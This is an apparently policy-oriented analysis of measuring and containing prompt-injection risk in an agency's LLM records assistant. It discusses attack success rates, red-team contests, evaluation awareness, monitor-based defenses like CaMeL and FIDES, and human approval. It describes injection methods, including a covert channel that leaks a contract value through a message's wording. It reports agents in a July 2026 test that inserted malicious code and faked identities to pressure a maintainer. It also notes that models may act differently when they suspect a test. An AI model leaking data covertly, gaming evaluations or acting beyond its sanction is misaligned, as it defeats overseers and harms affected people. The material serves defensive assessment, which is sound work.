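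Reproducibility is still useful for investigating failures. Suppose the assistant mails a contract to an outsider, and the agency has logged the full input, the seed, the model version and the server's settings. An investigator can replay the run in isolation, with the mail tool disconnected, and see the same command. The investigator can then repeat the run with a different email removed from the input each time. If the command disappears without a particular email, that email contributed to it. Without reproducible software, the investigator would need many runs at each step to separate the email's effect from chance.

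The agency can use the same replay to check a repair. If the agency changes the operator's instructions and the assistant now refuses, the repair works for that input. An attacker's next email will be worded differently, so the agency needs further tests to find out which other inputs the repair works for.

Removing randomness makes a test result general when an assessor can test every possible input. Suppose another agency uses a model to draft replies to 60 fixed forms, with no free text and no retrieved documents. An assessor can run all 60 once on reproducible software and know how the system will respond to each until somebody changes it. An assessor can't test the records assistant this way, because it reads mail that outsiders write.

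### Grouping inputs that a model treats alike

For an assistant that reads free text, a few reproducible tests would be enough only if its inputs fell into known equivalence classes. Nobody has found such classes for a language model, but an agency could propose a group of inputs and test whether the model handles them the same way.

The assessor would have to define a group of requests before seeing any results, such as all requests of up to 50 words to send a controlled record to a private address. The assessor would test a few of these requests and predict that the assistant will treat the rest the same way. People who have not seen those tests would then write new requests that fit the definition. If the assistant sends a record in response to any of them, the group is too broad.

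Even a successful trial would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for requests that such people write. The assistant might respond differently to someone deliberately looking for an exception.

A firmer grouping would have to be based on how the model works internally, and researchers have found some leads. In *Question, Then Affirm*, they copied some of the numbers the network had computed for a question into its processing of the matching statement. Copying the numbers for 22 tokens at one of the network's 64 layers removed the refusal in all seven cases they tried. Copying only the numbers for the punctuation mark changed none of them, so the question mark alone did not explain the difference.

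*Mood Matters* reports that researchers identified a single internal pattern in a model using only conditional requests. Strengthening this pattern made the model refuse requests in every grammatical form they tested. Weakening it produced harmful answers in only 8 percent of cases, which suggests that the model's refusals also depend on what a request means.

An assessor would need the pattern not only to switch refusals on and off but also to predict whether the assistant will refuse untested requests. If its predictions were reliable, the assessor could group requests by the strength of the pattern and test a few from each group, with extra tests near the point where refusals stop. The agency would need access to the model's weights to do this, and it would have to revalidate the groups for each new version of the model.

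## Does a failure rate measured in a test predict what an attacker achieves?

Suppose the records assistant completes 299 test runs without a failure, so the assessor can put its failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. That bound holds for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. An outsider who wants a contract file writes the email they think is most likely to work, rather than drawing one at random, and tries another if it fails.

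For attacks, the figure to estimate is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. The rate means little without a description of the attacker and the number of attempts, because a change in either can change the rate by a large factor.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose each hostile email has a 1 percent chance of making the assistant send a record, regardless of what it contains or how many earlier emails failed. The chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. That chance passes 50 percent at the 69th email.

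Suppose instead that 1 percent of hostile emails always work and the rest never do. A randomly chosen email still has a 1 percent chance of working, but the result of 100 attempts depends on how the attacker uses them.

| How the assistant fails | What the attacker does | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 1% chance | Sends any emails | 1% | 10% | 63% |
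| 1% of emails always work | Repeats one random email | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% of emails always work | Sends a new random email each time | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% of emails always work | Sends an email already known to work | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An assessor who tries many different emails once each would measure a failure rate of about 1 percent whether every email has a 1 percent chance of working or 1 percent of emails always work. The difference matters most after an attacker's first success. If every email has the same small chance, the next attempt still has a 1 percent chance of working. If certain emails always work, the attacker can reuse the successful one to take a record whenever they like, and can pass it on to others.

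An attacker can also make many attempts with one email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes one of them. If a thousand employees ask the records assistant for a summary and each run has a 1 percent chance of a leak, the agency should expect about ten leaks from that email.

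To keep the chance of any leak in 1,000 independent attempts below 5 percent, the agency would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 1 in 19,500 per attempt. By the zero-failure bound, an assessor would need about 58,400 runs without a leak to show this. Even then, the result would cover only attacks like the ones in the test, and real attackers can use others.

### NIST's hijacking experiments

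NIST's AI center, CAISI, measured how much better an attack works when it is designed for a particular model, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025, updated December 2025). The center uses *agent hijacking* to mean prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. CAISI stood for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but by October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

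The experiments used AgentDojo, an open-source test from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank) and the tools an agent uses in each. In every scenario, the agent has a legitimate task from a user and comes across data in which an attacker has planted a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI's agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

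CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against this model using a random selection of user tasks from the workspace setting, then tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. AgentDojo's strongest attack had succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though the team hadn't designed them for those settings.

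The model was the same in both measurements. An assessor who ran AgentDojo's own attacks thousands of times would have obtained a narrow confidence interval around 11 percent, correct for those attacks, and more runs would not have moved it toward 81 percent. Holding back some of the tasks was a good precaution, because the higher figure might otherwise have come from attacks that worked only on the tasks the team had practiced on. The 81 percent figure is for the best of the new attacks, which seems fair, since an attacker would also use their best one.

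CAISI also reported results for five malicious tasks separately. The mildest was sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient. The most elaborate was emailing out the five largest files in the user's cloud storage, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but downloading and running a malicious script succeeded more often than that, and stealing the files succeeded much less often. An agency worried about controlled records would care mainly about the theft of files, for which the average is far too high.

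When CAISI made 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. Two independent attempts with a 57 percent chance each would have given about 82 percent, so repetition helped much less than the simple formula predicts. This is probably because the tasks differed. Repetition adds little to a task that nearly always succeeds, and it may not help with one that nearly always fails.

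### Competitions with hundreds of attackers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old, so its 81 percent does not indicate how current models would perform. Public competitions have since tested newer models with far more attackers than an agency could hire.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks aimed at leaking confidential information succeeded 7.8 percent of the time when the attacker talked to the agent directly, and 29.8 percent of the time when the attacker planted text in data that the agent read. An attacker could plant text this way in any outside mail that the records assistant opens.

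The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one query, the models broke the rules for 20 to 60 percent of the target behaviors. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100 percent for most models.

Gray Swan ran a later contest that dealt only with planted text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, which helped analyze the data, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such contests are especially useful for models that already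 resist known attacks.

A rate of 0.5 percent would meet the agency's 1 percent threshold, but Opus 4.5's failures were not spread evenly. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it in 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants chose their own scenarios, so the attempts were not evenly spread either. Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks against the same models. For the Claude and GPT families, which were among the hardest to attack, at least half worked again. These models therefore seem more like an assistant that certain emails reliably defeat than one that fails at random.

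The success rate also leaves out some failures that would matter under AC-4. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. But a leaked contract violates the agency's policy whether or not the employee notices. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer gave no sign of it about 24 percent of the time, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was about 16 percent.

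On the other hand, the participants knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the conversation before their planted text, knew which action to aim for and could see which tools the agent had used. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But a skilled attacker could exceed these rates, because they are averages over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners, and a few skilled participants contributed a disproportionate share of the successes.

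The researchers also found that successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Twice as many attempts would probably have produced about twice as many successful attacks, so the number of successes depends as much on the contest's length as on the model.

### Success rates in system cards

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Several of Anthropic's system cards give attack success rates by number of attempts, so the formula for independent attempts can be checked against real models. The table uses figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI's results. The last column shows what the result would have been if every attempt had the same independent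 chance of success.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99% |

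Repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate in every case, but by less than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, the prediction is close at ten attempts and far too high at 100, which is consistent with some test cases being much harder to attack than others. Reporting only the 4.7 percent would therefore greatly understate what a persistent attacker could achieve, while extrapolating from it with the formula would overstate it.

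The setting mattered as much as the number of attempts. With added safeguards, Opus 4.6 failed in 57.1 percent of cases after 200 attack attempts at the graphical interface. In a restricted coding environment, it did not fail once in 200 attempts, even without the safeguards. An agency therefore can't apply a rate measured on another kind of task to an assistant that reads mail.

Newer models resist attacks much better. The Decoder reported that attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, compared with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. Browser agents running on Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 test scenarios. By the zero-failure bound, their failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3 percent.

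An official also can't tell from the 2.0 percent how often an attacker would succeed with 1,000 attempts. If the same 2 percent of cases always fail and the others never do, the rate would still be 2 percent. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the rate would be about 74 percent. A developer could narrow this range by publishing rates for several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5.

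Anthropic's September system cards report further progress. Fable 5.1 was its most robust model to date on the external prompt injection benchmark. The company tested it with its usual fallback, in which an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer requests that a filter has blocked. An agency would need the same arrangement to rely on the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. But in tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The records assistant has to resist both instructions planted in outsiders' emails and improper requests from employees, and doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other.

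### Whether a model recognizes a test

All these figures come from tests, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Some of the examples developers use to train models resemble evaluations, and invented names or an oddly convenient contract file could be enough to distinguish a test from real use.

A test can also be hard to keep separate from real use, as an incident in July 2026 showed. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's account, in which AI agents in a cybersecurity test acted against what were "in practice, real people and organisations". The institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test attempts, and knew of no resulting harm. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI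 had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

Even a better result in such a test would be hard to interpret. Suppose a newer model attacked less often than an older one but more often said that it was being tested. The attack rate alone would not show whether the newer model behaves better in general or only when it recognizes a test.

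Nobody had hijacked the agents in the July incident. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "SI control incident" for cases like this, in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act as it did. But the assessor faces the same problem. Suppose the records assistant goes through 1,000 test runs. In 600 of them, it writes something that suggests it has recognized a test, and it never breaks the rule. In the other 400, it breaks the rule eight times. The overall failure rate is 0.8 percent, but the rate in those 400 runs is 2 percent, which may be closer to what will happen in daily use.

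Splitting the results like this takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is not conclusive. The runs in which the assistant mentioned a test may have contained cruder attacks, which it would have resisted anyway. It may also have recognized a test in other runs without mentioning it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". UK AISI has separately warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its own tests might not catch this.

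A test could also overstate the failure rate if the assistant recognizes that it is being tested. For example, an assistant might send a contract more readily if it thinks the contract is fake.

An assessor can reduce the problem by basing test requests on real ones and by giving dummy records the length, layout and clutter of real files. The agency can also have its red team send hostile emails to the assistant while employees are using it, provided a separate safeguard stops real records from leaving. If the assistant fails more often in live use than in the laboratory, the agency should distrust the laboratory figure.

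### Effort as a measure of resistance

People who favor testing can reasonably reply that a success rate is misleading on its own, so the assessor should report the attacker's knowledge, budget and number of attempts with it. The assessor might write that two testers who knew the assistant's instructions and tools, but could not see its output, spent five days on 2,000 attempts and obtained three controlled records. An official can then ask whether the agency's real attackers know more or have more time than the testers did.

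NIST is working on a common vocabulary for such descriptions. Its November 2026 draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks by when in a system's life they happen and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents, includes a new index of them, and should inform future guides for assessing AI systems. An assessor could use its categories to describe the attacker the testers were imitating, but would still have to add how many attempts the testers made and how long they took.

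SP 800-53A already asks for most of this when the assessors act as attackers. According to *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, the scope of an effective penetration test has to include at least:

- the environment and the attack surface, which can include email accounts
- the kind of attacker the testers will imitate, such as a casual attacker, a criminal organization or a nation-state
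- the attacker's objective
- the time and resources the testers will spend
- the rules of engagement

The testers work with the documents that such an attacker would probably have. The effort they need to break in serves "as an indicator of the penetration resistance of the system". This measure suits a language model well because it does not require the system to behave the same way twice. If a team needed 2,000 attempts to break into the records assistant, that is some evidence of its resistance, even if the next attempt would have gone differently.

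The guidance is ambiguous about whether such a test can support a finding. It presents penetration testing "not as a means to verify" a system's security features, but as a way to understand the system, find weaknesses and estimate an adversary's effort. However, it also lists validating existing controls among the things an effective test does.

A successful attack is easy to interpret. If the testers make the assistant send a controlled record outside, AC-4 is other than satisfied, however much effort they needed. An unsuccessful attack is harder, because the determination statement for AC-4 is about whether the agency's authorizations are enforced, and the testers have shown only that they could not get around them in the time available. Anderson's panel made the same complaint about hired attackers in 1972. To record a finding of satisfied on this evidence alone, the assessor would need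 a statement about effort, which the agency could add as a control of its own:

> Testers with [organization-defined knowledge and access], making at most [organization-defined number] attempts over [organization-defined period], do not cause the records assistant to send a controlled record outside the agency.

Safe manufacturers use ratings of this kind. A TL-30 rating means that testers with specified tools could not open the safe's door in 30 minutes. A buyer knows that a burglar with more time may get in, and can have a guard check the safe more often than every 30 minutes. Similarly, an agency could limit how many messages the assistant reads from one outside sender in a day, although an attacker with many addresses could get around the limit.

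One team's failure is also weak evidence of what other attackers would achieve. All 2,000 attempts came from the same people, who may have shared the same blind spots, so the team is closer to a single trial than to 2,000. If five separate teams all failed, the zero-failure bound would rule out only success rates above about 45 percent among comparable teams. Ruling out rates above 5 percent would take 59 teams, which few agencies could afford. A public competition can recruit that many attackers, but it usually tests a model in simulated deployments instead of the agency's own system.

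The effort an attack takes can also fall suddenly, because a second attacker may only have to copy an email that worked for the first, whereas a second burglar still needs the tools and the half hour. The copied email may come from an attack on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44 and 81 percent worked, depending on the model. If the agency bases its finding on 2,000 failed attempts, it should therefore keep testing the assistant with newly published attacks and withdraw the finding as soon as one works.

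## Which control requirements can an enforcement point decide?

An agency has good reason to let fixed rules decide as many requirements as possible, because a newly published attack does not invalidate a finding based on a gateway. Most of the catalog, including the controls on door locks, staff training and backups, does not depend on a language model. It remains an open question which requirements fixed rules can decide among the rest, such as the 100 controls that Kressel and colleagues think AI may affect.

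### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes which rules a program can enforce by watching another program run and stopping it before it breaks one. Such a monitor has information only about the steps taken so far in one run, not about future steps or what the program would have done with different data. Firewalls, reference monitors and the gateway work this way.

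Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule meets three conditions:

- Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that some definite bad thing never happens.

The rule "Never send a labeled file outside the agency" meets all three conditions. The violation is a single step, sending a labeled file to an outside address, and the monitor can read the label and the address before that step happens. Rules that depend on earlier actions can qualify too, as Basin et al. (2012) note for history-based access rules. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Its monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and blocks sending in the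 second. The gateway's session label is a four-state version of this.

The requirement "Reveal nothing about the file" fails the first condition. Suppose a hostile email contains instructions for the records assistant to write "See you Tuesday" to a supplier if a contract is worth more than $1 million, and "See you Wednesday" if it isn't. A monitor checking the message "See you Tuesday" would detect nothing wrong. The message reveals that the contract is worth more than $1 million only because the assistant would have written something else if it weren't, and the monitor can't observe that other run because it never took place.

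A monitor can still prevent this leak by enforcing a stricter rule, as Schneider points out in a footnote. The gateway enforces such a rule through its session label, so it also blocks harmless mail.

A requirement can meet the three conditions and still be impossible for an enforcement point to decide. "Never email a false statement" meets them, since each violation is the sending of a particular email. But the monitor would have to detect that a statement is false, and no known set of fixed rules can do that reliably for free text. An enforcement point can decide a requirement only if a violation becomes evident at a definite step and the agency's systems supply the facts needed to detect it.

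A monitor that can only stop a program also can't make it finish a job. In another of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, a monitor keeps the merchant from doing anything except providing what the customer bought, but the merchant can still stop work. Similarly, the gateway can't guarantee that the assistant answers a records request on time.

### Ten requirements in three groups

The table applies these tests to ten requirements from NIST's catalog.

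| Who or what can decide | Control | What the agency must do | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce approved authorizations for access | The employee's identity and the file's access list settle each request |
| Fixed rules | AC-4, information flow enforcement | Enforce approved authorizations for where information goes, under the agency's flow policy | Label and destination settle each case, if the policy uses those terms |
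| Fixed rules | AC-6(10), privileged functions | Stop ordinary users from running privileged functions | A list of roles and functions settles each command |
| Fixed rules | AU-12, audit record generation | Generate records of chosen types of event | The gateway can write a record before it carries out a tool call |
| Partly fixed rules | AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks require | Rules can enforce a list of permissions, but someone has to judge what a task requires |
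| Partly fixed rules | AC-3(9), controlled release | Release information only to systems with specified safeguards, after validating that it is appropriate to release | A program can check the recipient, but whether release is appropriate may depend on the content |
| Partly fixed rules | AC-21, information sharing | Help users match a partner's authorizations to the information's restrictions | A program can compare the two, but the control covers cases that need a user's discretion |
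| Meaning | AC-22, publicly accessible content | Review content before posting it, to keep out nonpublic information | A summary can disclose a controlled fact in new words |
| Meaning | AC-4(23), modify non-releasable information | Change or remove information that may not cross between security domains | A program can delete marked fields, but a complete redaction also removes unmarked clues |
| Meaning | SI-18, quality of personal information | Check that personal information is accurate and complete | A label can record where a statement came from, but not whether it is true |

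Some placements depend on how the agency fills in the control's blanks. AC-4 is in the top group because the agency can write "no email from a controlled session to an outside address". If it wrote "no email that reveals controlled information", AC-4 would belong in the bottom group. AC-4(23) could move up for a database in which "non-releasable" means three named fields. An agency can make a requirement much easier to assess by changing its own policy, without any change to the NIST catalog.

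AC-22 doesn't require software. The agency designates people who may publish information and trains them to keep nonpublic material out. The control depends on a language model only if the agency uses one to review that information.

### CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and their successors

Researchers have built several systems that put fixed checks between a model and its tools, and have tested them on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace NIST used in its hijacking experiments.

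*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. One reads only trusted material, mainly the user's request, and writes a short Python program of tool calls. The other has no tools. It reads untrusted mail and files and returns values such as a date or a summary. A hostile email can therefore distort a summary, but it can't add a step to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value came from, and checks the security policy before each tool call.

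*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. A planning model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the session's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable, which the planning model can pass to another tool without reading it. If the planning model needs to know something about the data, an isolated model can answer in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer, for example, limits the influence of any hostile text to one bit. The policy blocks consequential actions chosen under the influence of untrusted text, and messages to anyone not allowed to read the data in them.

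Progent restricts tool calls by tool name and arguments instead of tracking labels. An example rule in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether a change would permit any new tool call. If it would, the change needs approval. An organization can also add permanent rules that task rules can't override, which could include an agency's ban on sending controlled records.

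Two successors to CaMeL appeared in 2026. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built an agent called Randori and proved that its label tracking is sound. Randori runs its program on simulated tools before using real ones. The program may "endorse" untrusted data for a sensitive use, but only before it sees any untrusted data. Multi-CaMeL, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, extends CaMeL to groups of agents.

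| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2, rerun by Garby and colleagues | 1 of 240 completed runs without policy checks, 0 of 231 with them | 67% without checks, 38% with them |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 with no defense, 0 with policy checks | 84% with no defense, 50% with FIDES and checks |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% with no defense, 1.0% with Progent | About the same |
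| Randori | AgentDojo banking, three models | 2 of 1,296 runs | 65% to 75%, depending on the model |
| Multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, five models | 12.9% with no defense, 0.0% with multi-CaMeL | On a separate set of 112 tasks, 25 percentage points fewer than with no defense |

The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged from their count of attacks.

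The security results are impressive, but some of the attacks were easy to stop. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack required a tool call that a program written for the task would never contain, so CaMeL's two-model design generally defeats them without any policy. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defense. Costa and colleagues also marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas an agency labeling its own data would have to guess which fields an attacker might reach.

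### Which tasks the systems lose

In many of the lost tasks, outside text legitimately determines what the agent should do. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payment because an attacker could have written the file, and Costa and colleagues count most such failures as intended. The records assistant would have the same trouble with a request to follow whatever instructions are in a supplier's latest email.

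The choice of policy greatly affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on the same enforcement software. The agent completed 33.2 percent of AgentDojo's harmless tasks under the FIDES policy, and 62.5 percent under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. With only AgentDojo's own filter, which limits the list of tools, it completed 83.7 percent. Garby and colleagues report a similar loss for TypeGuard, which checks agents' code in the programming language Haskell. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

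More capable models seem to lose less. Individual CaMeL agents lost an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, but 13.4 points with the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those tests used no security policies, so the loss came mainly from having to commit to a program before seeing any data, and adding a policy would probably increase it.

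These figures don't predict what an agency would lose by enforcing its one rule about controlled records. AgentDojo's policies guard against many kinds of harmful action, whereas the agency's gateway mainly blocks mail sent outside the agency from controlled sessions. The banking figures are also imprecise because they come from only 16 different tasks, which gives CaMeL's 38 percent a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way.

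For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version of CaMeL and 29.6 times for a version of FIDES, which calls its planner again at every step. Altered images on the screen still got past the strongest added checks.

### Mistakes in the rules and in the tracking

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, even when the rule is wrong. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that inserted the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the model were already compromised. Attacks succeeded despite enforcement in 18 of 609 combinations of task and attack, four of them because the policy had left out a combination of actions. *SPA* (2026) warns that detailed rules for each tool can express more than a single rule about labels, but that the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete.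 *Progent* has a related weakness, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), because hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model that updates the rules to relax them. The solver detects any such change, but someone still has to reject it.

The tracking software can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL that affects programs that make decisions based on a secret. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an email because the variable is still "yes", and the recipient learns that the balance is high. FIDES isn't designed to stop such leaks. It tracks data copied from one place to another, but someone who can see which tools the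 agent uses may still infer a little from its choices.

A gateway that labels the whole session avoids the problem in CaMeL, because the label rises as soon as the assistant reads the secret, whatever the program does next. Finer tracking blocks less harmless work but requires more code, which is harder for an assessor to examine completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's Python with a simpler language designed for security, because features such as exceptions make Python programs hard to analyze. An agency with one firm rule is probably better off with the cruder gateway, at least until it knows how much work the gateway blocks.

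### A permitted email with a false statement

Suppose an employee asks the records assistant to tell a supplier when bids are due. The public notice gives March 20, but the assistant writes March 30. The gateway still sends the email, because the session is public, the policy allows public information to leave, and confidentiality labels don't indicate whether a date is correct.

A trust mark would help only if the wrong date came from an outsider's email, and in that case the gateway would also hold a message with the correct date. If the assistant misread a trusted notice, no label would indicate a problem.

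Randori's two failures were similar. The user had told the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The program had endorsed the file, so the payment went through. CaMeL's designers reported the same case and treated it as outside CaMeL's scope. Garby and colleagues could block the attack by forbidding endorsement, but Randori then completed fewer legitimate tasks. With one of the models, it completed them in 30 of 48 runs instead of 36.

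### Controlled content in an unlabeled document

If the assistant reads a controlled contract and saves a paraphrase as a new document, label tracking still covers the paraphrase because the new document inherits the session's label.

The gateway doesn't catch the same paraphrase if someone retypes it in another program. An employee might read the assistant's summary on screen and type the main figures into a new document there. A colleague might then ask the assistant to email that document to a supplier. If the gateway treats a missing label as unknown, it blocks the email. If the records system labels all new documents internal, the gateway allows the email when the colleague is a records officer. If the default label is public, it allows the email for any colleague. The assessor should therefore run one test to find out what label a new document gets.

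Labels can also be lost when data passes between programs that each work correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the summary to the outsider as well as to Julie. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by passing data separately from instructions and keeping the labels attached to the data. An assessor can look for the same weakness wherever one program passes information to another.

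### Human approval

When fixed rules don't settle a case, the gateway can hold the message until a person decides. Progent has the best result for this approach. In its tests, 1.0 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded when every proposed expansion of the rules was approved automatically, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6 percent of rule changes were expansions, so approvals need not interrupt people often.

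That result shows what a careful reviewer can achieve when the task is to remove inappropriate rules, but an employee at work mostly wants the email to go out. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see many requests approve them without thinking, and of attackers who trick the approver. Shi and colleagues also list users' mistakes as a remaining risk. On a second benchmark, ASB, 3.9 percent of attacks succeeded against Progent, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of harmless ones. Shi and colleagues thought people would also struggle to identify the attacker's tools unless they already knew which tools to trust. *Bounded Agents* only simulates human approval. None of these experiments measured how well employees make such decisions over months of ordinary work.

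An agency can measure this itself by planting dummy forbidden messages among the real requests for approval. If employees reject 59 out of 59, the assessor can rule out a miss rate above 5 percent for messages of that kind. The planted messages should be rare, or employees will start looking for them. If one request in 100 is a dummy and ten employees each see 20 requests a day, the test takes about 30 working days.

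Lo and colleagues tie each approval to one operation, so that permission to send one email can't release a different one. Before approving, the employee should also see the full text, the recipient and the source of the content. Even then, an employee who doesn't know the bid deadline won't notice the wrong date. If the agency's policy on controlled records has no exceptions, approval shouldn't be able to override the ban.

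### Evidence that would settle the dispute

People who favor enforcement outside the model and people who doubt it can do enough disagree partly about how much useful work it would block. Benchmarks can't measure that for federal offices, but a pilot could. The assistant would draft emails, employees would check and send them, and the gateway would record which drafts it would have blocked. Staff would then sort those drafts into forbidden and harmless. If 100 of 1,000 drafts were harmless but would have been blocked, the loss would be 10 percent, with a margin of error of about two points if the drafts were independent. The agency should also count the time employees spend on approvals and on starting new sessions.

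A loss of 1 or 2 percent would make it hard to justify relying on a model's refusals for the rule about controlled records. A loss of 40 percent would pressure the agency to loosen the rules or let a model judge the content, and the assessor would again need to estimate a failure rate. Several agencies would have to run the pilot, because an office that handles mostly public records would lose much less than one that works mostly with contracts.

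The other disagreement is about what counts as evidence. To settle it, someone would have to go through the relevant controls, perhaps starting with the list of 100 from Kressel and colleagues, and assign each determination statement to fixed rules, a person, the model or a combination of them. Each entry would name the evidence an assessor should accept, such as a complete test of the gateway's cases for AC-4 or planted messages for a human reviewer. Assessors from different agencies could then assign the same statements independently. If they agreed on a control, an authorizing official would know what a finding of "satisfied" meant in another agency's report. Any disagreements would show NIST which controls need clearer wording, which it could supply in its planned overlays.
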